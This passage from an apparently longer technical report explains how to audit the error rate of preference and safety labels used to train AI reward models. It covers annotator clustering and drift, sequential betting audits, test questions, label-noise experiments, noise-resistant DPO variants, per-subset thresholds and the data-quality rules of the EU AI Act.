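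The design effect is still useful for planning. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that another label from an annotator already in the sample may cost less than one from a new annotator, but that the precision from a given number of labels can depend on how the researcher spreads them across annotators. The paper suggests using pilot data to compare the precision and cost of different plans. An auditor can choose a plan this way and then run a test that is valid for it.

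### How strongly labels cluster

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes labelling error to item difficulty, the annotator's stable habits and noise that varies between sessions. Recent studies differ on which matters most. Few compare labels with a reference label, so they mostly show how judgements cluster rather than how errors cluster.

In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen to express the emotion of a sentence. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variance that the study attributed to random factors, compared with 7.3% for differences in item difficulty. Removing any one annotator could change which model ranked first, and one model's rank ranged from first to last. If one annotator's errors in preference labels had a correlation of 0.29, 59 labels from that annotator would carry about as much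 information as three independent labels. However, ratings of emojis by three people are weak evidence of what that correlation would be.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examined how reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent's interviews. One reviewer's scores were on average 0.77 standard deviations lower than another's, and they were lower in every batch. The reviewer predicted a recording's score much better than the fortnight it came from did. The gap between the two reviewers was 1.40 standard deviations for the agent's response delays but only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation, so a large gap on one criterion doesn't imply a large gap on another, even between the same two people.

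The evidence for preferences is more direct but harder to interpret. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, inferred a "true" preference for each comparison from all the votes, then estimated how reliably each annotator matched it. In the preference dataset MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.646 out of 1, with a long tail partly due to annotators who had labelled few items. The score averages an annotator's accuracy over three cases: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. Someone who always recognized the better response but never declared a tie would score only 0.67, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an annotator often chose the worse response.

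Clusters can form around items rather than annotators. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) rated how thoroughly AI developers and outside groups report on social impacts, and found larger differences between items than between annotators in five of seven categories. For sensitive content, the standard deviation was 1.50 between items and 0.31 between annotators. Annotator reliability can also vary continuously, without a separate group of bad annotators like the six people in the example who got everything wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues found this pattern in the consistency of people who rated harmful prompts in PluriHarms, so removing the few worst annotators wouldn't remove the problem.

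Annotators who secretly use AI tools could create clusters that a list of annotators would not reveal. If twenty people paste their tasks into the same model, they will all copy its mistakes. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) cites evidence from 2023 that crowdworkers may use language models to work faster. Its researchers prohibited AI use, blocked browser agents, flagged participants who selected and copied text, and discarded the flagged annotations. They acknowledge that no protocol can rule out AI use. It's hard to know how common AI use is in preference and safety labelling because people who break the rules have a reason to hide it.

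*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that statistical comparisons of AI systems looked less conclusive after allowing for differences between raters. Its method needs persistent rater identifiers, which public datasets often omit. An auditor who draws labels uniformly from the whole list doesn't need these identifiers. Mistakes shared by AI labellers don't invalidate such an audit either, unless the reviewer makes them too.

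### Fatigue, drift and new guidelines

An auditor who checks only the first week's labels can miss a later decline in quality. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. The decline isn't visible in the figure for the whole project, which was 0.76 and counts as "excellent" on the usual scale.

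Two of the three students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests they were paying less attention. Working faster doesn't seem to explain the decline in agreement. The biggest increase in speed came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and the largest fall in agreement came after speed levelled off. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but students working at the same time may have discussed the tweets. Because agreement doesn't measure accuracy, we can't tell from the study how much the error rate rose.

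Drift can happen in jumps. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether a rhetorical device in research papers was annoying. One of them labelled two batches on different days, and marked 5.6% of the 2026 examples as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so checking for a gradual trend within one session would have missed the change. Because the items appeared in random order, the shift affected every type of paper alike, which made comparisons between types more reliable than the overall rate.

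The same study secretly repeated 80 items for each annotator. One annotator kept the original label on 61 of them and the other on 67. An auditor can use hidden repeats to check the reviewer, whose standards may also drift during a long audit. A reviewer who begins to miss half the errors partway through could let a bad set pass, as in the earlier example where an 8% error rate looked like 4%. The direction of the changes matters as well as their number, because a reviewer who becomes more lenient will mostly change verdicts from "wrong" to "correct".

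*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, discussed at the start, proposes a more specific cause of drift. Stressful or distressing work may change what annotators prefer, and may shift people who work under the same conditions in the same direction. Collecting more labels wouldn't average out such a shift. The paper offers five testable predictions and an audit plan but doesn't measure the effect. It notes that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking. It adds that datasets usually lack records of what annotators saw earlier, how long they had worked and when they took breaks.

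Labelling guidelines can change during a project. In *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical terms, annotators initially left "brain" unmarked but later labelled it as an anatomical location. They also began to label "died" and "death" as complications. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a dataset for detecting mental health crises, added a category for child abuse and endangerment after the second round of labelling. Once the guideline was stable, the project switched from two annotators per item to one and brought in two more experts. Early and late labels in such a project can follow different rules, come from different annotators and receive different amounts of checking.

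Suppose annotators made the first 2,000 of 10,000 labels under an old guideline, and 20% of those labels are wrong under the final version. If 2% of the other 8,000 are wrong, the whole set has 560 errors, or 5.6%. An auditor who samples only recent batches sees an error rate of about 2% and will probably certify a bad set. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), which presents a dataset of clinical trial results, reports revising 500 abstracts already labelled under the first version of its guideline after a late change. For a betting audit, the supplier should make such revisions before freezing the list of labels, and the auditor should then sample from the whole list.

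### Auditing a stream of labels

Some owners want to monitor labels as they arrive. If the auditor checks them in that order and stops as soon as the audit certifies them, the certificate may be accurate only for the early labels. Suppose the first 100 labels are all correct and 10% of the next 900 are wrong. With the largest stake, the auditor always certifies after 59 reviews, although 9% of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

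Continuing to sample throughout the stream doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose equal-sized batches alternate between a day team that gets 10% of labels wrong and a night team that makes no errors, starting with the day team. The average error rate over the batches so far is never below 5%. The auditor draws one label at random from each batch, notices the pattern, bets nothing on the day team and bets the maximum allowed on the night team. After 118 batches, 59 of them from the night team, the score is 20.6 and the auditor certifies.

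The auditor fixed every stake before seeing the verdict, as the rules require, and the test worked correctly. But the hypothesis it tested was that the error rate is at least 5% in every batch. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the rate was below 5% in at least one batch, and it was below 5% in every night batch. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) calls this kind of hypothesis a strong null and contrasts it with a weak null, which concerns the average over time. In its example, one weather forecaster is slightly better than another on Sundays and much worse on every other day. A test can correctly reject the claim that the first forecaster is never better, even though that forecaster is worse on average.

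*A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) also gives a counterexample in which a test that is valid for the strong hypothesis becomes invalid for the average when the stakes change. An auditor could run into this problem without noticing any pattern, because ALPHA and similar rules raise the stake after a run of correct labels and lower it after errors. If quality comes in long waves, the auditor will tend to bet more in good periods than in bad ones. Shuffling a fixed list prevents this because the draws then have no good or bad periods.

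One repair is to use the same stake throughout. If p_i is the error rate in batch i, the average factor for a label drawn from it is

1 + λ(ε − p_i)

Good batches have factors above 1 and bad batches have factors below 1. The product of t nonnegative numbers is at most their average raised to the power t. With a constant stake, the average of these factors is 1 + λ(ε − p̄), where p̄ is the average error rate so far. This is at most 1 whenever p̄ is at or above the threshold ε, so gains on good batches then can't outweigh losses on bad ones. By the same argument as in Ville's inequality, there is at most a 5% chance that the score is ever 20 or more while the average error rate is at or above the threshold.

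In the two-team example, a fixed stake of 0.632 multiplies the expected score by about 0.968 for each day batch and 1.032 for each night batch, so each day-night pair multiplies it by about 0.999. The mixture method from earlier also works here, because it averages the scores of many fixed stakes.

The batches must be the same size, or the auditor must give larger ones more weight. The claim also covers only the batches up to that point. A bad month could later push the average back over the threshold, so the auditor must check that the score is still at least 20 before repeating the claim. If the error rate is steady at 2% and the threshold is 5%, the first certificate takes about 247 reviews, or 25 days at ten reviews a day.

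Another solution is a confidence sequence for the running average. The method in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* gives an interval at every step, and with 95% probability all the intervals contain the running average at their step. *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* (2026) bets against the strong hypothesis and uses a confidence sequence for the weak one when an algorithm has to choose between two ways of splitting incoming data.

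An owner who doesn't need an immediate answer can avoid these complications by freezing each month's labels as a separate list and auditing each list in random order. Each certificate then covers one month's labels, even if the error rate changed during the month.

### Flagged items and test questions

Quality teams often have checked labels before an audit begins, and reusing them would save money, but the team usually didn't choose them at random. If it reviewed the most suspicious labels, as with the flagged HH-RLHF pairs, the sample overstates the error rate and a good set may fail. A sample containing only labels on which two annotators agreed probably understates the rate, so a bad set may pass. An auditor can use such labels to predict where errors are or to choose the first stake, but shouldn't count them as random draws.

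Labelling companies mix test questions with known answers into ordinary tasks to check whether annotators are paying attention. But *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes research showing that workers can collectively identify these questions and answer them more carefully. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that this is easier when the pool of test questions is small, since workers see the same ones repeatedly and can flag them.

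Suppose annotators mislabel 1% of test questions and 8% of ordinary items. A check of 59 answers to test questions has a 55% chance of finding no errors, while a check of 59 randomly drawn ordinary labels has a 0.7% chance.

Test questions can give a misleadingly low error rate even if annotators don't recognize them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends choosing preference questions whose answers are highly certain. This makes sense for rewarding careful work, because annotators shouldn't lose pay over a matter of taste. But these questions are easier than the typical comparison, so accuracy on them doesn't show how well annotators judge close ones.

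Passing attention checks doesn't guarantee a low error rate either. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* included three checks in each bundle of 30 posts, each telling the participant which label to choose, and excluded the bundle if the participant failed two. Someone who paid no attention to a random 20% of the posts, and failed every check among them, would keep about 90% of their bundles. The checks are good at removing people who click at random, but an auditor still has to measure the errors that remain.

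The auditor can avoid all of these problems by choosing the sample after the annotators have finished. An annotator can't take special care over a label that the auditor hasn't yet selected. The supplier can still use test questions to train, pay and dismiss annotators.

### Labels that don't exist yet

A certificate covers only the labels on the auditor's list. If an owner certifies 10,000 labels and then buys another 10,000 from the same supplier, the first audit cannot certify the error rate of the new labels without further assumptions, because they had no chance of being selected.

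Even if the supplier makes errors independently and at a constant long-run rate, a good long-run rate doesn't guarantee a good batch. If the long-run rate is 4.5%, about a quarter of all batches of 1,000 labels will have an error rate of 5% or more by chance. If errors cluster, error rates vary more from batch to batch.

Hiring new annotators weakens the evidence further. Suppose ten annotators made the first set and the reviewer checked every label without finding an error. The error rate of that set is zero. But if 5% of the people the supplier might hire would get everything wrong, there is still a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen people would include none of them. The thousands of correct labels provide only ten observations about the supplier's hiring. Ruling out a 5% error rate across a large pool of potential annotators, at a 5% risk limit, would take 59 randomly chosen people with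 perfect work. Even 59 people would provide fewer than 59 independent observations if many of them secretly relied on the same AI model.

Keeping the same annotators avoids this problem, but they may still tire, receive a new guideline or start work on harder prompts. Noonan's result for cut-offs also applies only to new observations that are independent of the sample, and Noonan warns that future observations from groups already in the sample need a different analysis.

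For future labels, the owner can make random checks part of the supply contract. Each delivery is a new fixed list with its own random draws, and the owner can use earlier results to set the stake. If the last ten deliveries had error rates near 1%, an auditor who sets the stake for that rate will need about 121 reviews to certify the next one, provided its rate is also 1%. If quality has fallen, the same bet will lose money and the audit will take longer, but the risk limit will still hold.

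## Noise experiments and the choice of threshold

Most of the examples so far use a threshold of 5%, but nothing in the mathematics favours that number. One way to choose a threshold is to compare the harm that errors do with the cost of removing them. Let c be the cost of reviewing one label and h the harm done by each wrong label that stays in the set. Relabelling all N items costs cN and removes pN errors, so it pays for itself when

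p > c / h

If a review costs $2 and an error does $40 of harm, reviewing breaks even at an error rate of 5%, so 5% is a sensible threshold. If an error does $200 of harm, the threshold should be 1%. An owner can easily find out what a review costs, but the harm is much harder to estimate. Researchers have studied the harm by deliberately corrupting labels, training models on them and measuring how much worse the models become.

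### Swapping labels at random

Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) as reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs. Wu then tested them on pairs with the original labels, measuring pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher, and reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one.

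The reward margin halved at an estimated 16.3% label corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy fell much more slowly. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it dropped 17.4 points to roughly chance.

Random swaps should shrink the margin even if the model still ranks every pair correctly, so a halved margin need not mean that the rankings got worse. If 80% of annotators prefer response A, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of 1.39 points. Swapping 20% of the labels lowers A's share of the votes to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A still ranks first, but its lead falls by 46%, to 0.75 points.

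A reward model's rankings can also change more than its accuracy does. At 10% corruption, the model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, but many of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. At 50% corruption, the reward model's picks were no better than random ones. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

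On this evidence, a small share of random errors does little harm to average performance. If accuracy falls linearly up to 10% corruption, 5% corruption lowers it by about half a point. This figure may not hold for other models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments that replaced correct answers to reasoning problems with common wrong ones. In those experiments, Qwen models could still handle new problems after training on almost completely corrupted answers, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems.

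### Errors of strength, direction and bias

Some preference labels also record how much better one response is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrupted such labels in HelpSteer2, which annotators assign on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Random noise replaced a label with any of the seven levels. Their "systematic shift" noise moved a label one level up or down with equal probability. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers.

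| Labels corrupted | Average accuracy, shifts | Average accuracy, random | Safety accuracy, shifts | Safety accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 85.0% | 74.3% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 85.3% | 48.0% |

Random noise did much more harm than shifts. The results for shifts vary by almost four points without a clear pattern, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, 25% random noise made no difference.

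The shifts were as likely to go up as down, so they were not systematic in the usual sense. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse a preference. A random replacement reverses a preference three times in seven, so corrupting 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of preferences. The experiment suggests that mistakes about the strength of a preference matter much less than mistakes about its direction. An auditor of graded labels could therefore give one-level differences a small penalty in the weighted error rate described earlier.

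A real bias pushes labels in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that a reward model will learn such a bias as if it were a genuine preference. If 2% of labels are wrong at random, nearly all the labels for every type of prompt are still right. But if those errors all fall on one type that makes up 3% of the set, two thirds of its labels are wrong, and the model will probably learn the opposite of what people prefer for those prompts.

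Wu also tested errors concentrated on particular pairs. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the reward signal intact, whereas swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, the first kind of swap changed the ranking of 23% of test pairs and the second changed 40%. This is surprising because a mistake between two similar responses seems less serious. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, so Wu's result also suggests that random swaps understate the harm of natural errors.

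### Training methods that resist wrong labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the main model to favour the chosen responses without using a reward model. Standard DPO treats every label as correct, while newer versions use the partly trained model to determine how much to rely on each one.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1. If the model puts the probability of the recorded choice at P, their method, RW-DPO, uses

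wP + (1 − w)(1 − P)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 ignores the comparison, and a weight of 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead treats each comparison as a mixture of a correct label, a reversed label and a tie.

Luo and colleagues compared these methods on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. They then used a separate reward model to compare each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained without flips. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

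| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

In this experiment, even flipping 30% of the labels at random did no measurable harm to models trained with PLC-DPO or RW-DPO. RW-DPO's apparent improvement is within the variation between runs.

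But neither method reliably found the wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped comparisons, along with 11% to 13% of the others, so at most half of its flags were right. By Luo and colleagues' measure, PLC-DPO corrected flipped comparisons no more than the rest, so its resistance to noise may come from softening the training signal in general. Cho, Ahn and Yun warn against treating their method's weights as an audit of the dataset.

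There is also a mathematical limit to what any such method can find. Suppose the true score gap d between two responses is known and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. Luo and colleagues prove that the best possible guess about whether a single label is flipped is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

If 80% of people prefer one response, a randomly chosen person has a 20% chance of disagreeing with the majority, and if 60% prefer it, the chance is 40%. A flipped label looks the same as a sincere minority opinion, so finding errors on pairs where opinion is closely split requires another judgement, such as an audit reviewer's.

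Biased label errors are harder to guard against than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's preference data after flipping labels to favour shorter responses. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels, Dr. DPO, a noise-resistant method, did worse than ordinary DPO. Their own method, GAPO, was the most robust. It gives less weight to comparisons whose score gap shrinks sharply when the model changes slightly.

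GAPO also performed worse with random errors. With 20% random flips on a 7-billion-parameter model, its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 27.8%, compared with 35.7% in the main experiment without flips. An owner who plans to use a noise-resistant method therefore has some reason to accept more random errors, but little reason to accept more biased ones.

### What an average hides

None of these experiments can determine whether a threshold should be 2% or 5%. Most of the corruption rates were 10% or higher, and the labels were swapped in data that already contained errors, at a rate Wu puts at 10% to 15% for HH-RLHF. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, while Wu notes that production reward models typically have from 7 billion to more than 70 billion.

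The tests could also miss rare safety failures. If a model gives dangerous instructions for one prompt in 10,000, a random test of 2,000 prompts has an 18% chance of including at least one such failure. Wrong safety labels could double the failure rate without visibly changing the average score.

Rare failures matter because errors may be concentrated where they do the most harm. A 2% error rate in 10,000 labels means 200 errors. If all of them are in a 500-item safety subset, 40% of that subset is wrong. A set of the same size certified below 5% can have up to 499 errors, enough to make all but one of the safety labels wrong.

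Certifying N labels at a threshold of ε guarantees only that the error rate in a subset of n labels is below εN/n. To guarantee a rate below 5% in the safety subset, the auditor would have to certify the whole set at 0.25%. That would take at least 1,128 reviews, even if the auditor found no errors. Auditing the subset separately at 5% could take as few as 56 reviews.

### Certificates for each subset

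An owner can set a threshold for each subset, such as 1% for safety labels and 5% for everything else, and accept the whole set only if every subset passes. The owner can test each subset at the full risk limit, α, however many subsets there are.

To prove this, suppose at least one subset is bad, and call it b. The whole set can pass only if b passes, so

P(every subset passes) ≤ P(b passes) ≤ α

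The proof doesn't require the subsets' audits to be independent, so the subsets can overlap. One review can then count towards several subsets, provided the draws are valid for each. Waudby-Smith and colleagues use the same argument for elections with several winners, where an audit must confirm that every reported winner beat every reported loser.

The drawback is that good sets fail more often. If ten subsets are all good and each independently has a 90% chance of passing within its budget, all ten will pass only 35% of the time.

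An owner who reports only the subsets that pass needs a correction, just as a supplier who makes several attempts does. If 20 subsets are all bad and each has exactly a 5% chance of passing an independent audit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The 5% risk limit is valid for each certificate but not for the list as a whole. The same problem arises if the owner discards the subsets that fail and trains on the rest.

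The remedy is again for the owner to divide the overall risk limit among the subsets, which works even if the subsets' audits are not independent. With 20 subsets and an equal split of a 5% limit, each subset needs a score of 400 instead of 20, which doubles the expected number of reviews. For a large subset with 2% errors and a 5% threshold, the number rises from 247 to about 494.

Under either rule, the owner must define the subsets before the audit begins. Otherwise the owner could choose subsets to fit the errors the reviewer happened to find.

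### Thresholds in law and contracts

Article 10(3) of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk AI systems to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors" in view of their purpose. A recital to the Act makes clear that this includes the labels. Neither passage gives a maximum error rate that an audit could use as its threshold. A certificate at 5% would be useful evidence of data quality, but it might not satisfy the requirement if the developer could easily have corrected more errors.

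The requirement doesn't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Technical standards could eventually specify a numerical threshold. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the timeline.

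Other standards and private supply contracts may set their own limits, but a figure such as 95% accuracy isn't enough on its own. A contract that relies on a betting audit should specify the threshold and risk limit, along with who reviews the labels, which guideline applies, whether ties count as errors and whether each subset must meet the threshold.

The threshold also depends on how the owner will use the labels. Test labels may need a stricter threshold than training labels, because errors can change which model appears better. When a label on a yes-or-no safety test is wrong, a model that answered correctly loses a mark and a model that answered incorrectly gains one. An error rate of 1% can therefore change the difference between two models' scores by up to 2 percentage points. To be sure of ranking two models correctly when their true scores are 2 points apart, the owner needs an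 error rate below 1%. For a large test set, certifying this at a 5% risk limit takes at least 299 reviews, even if the reviewers find no errors.
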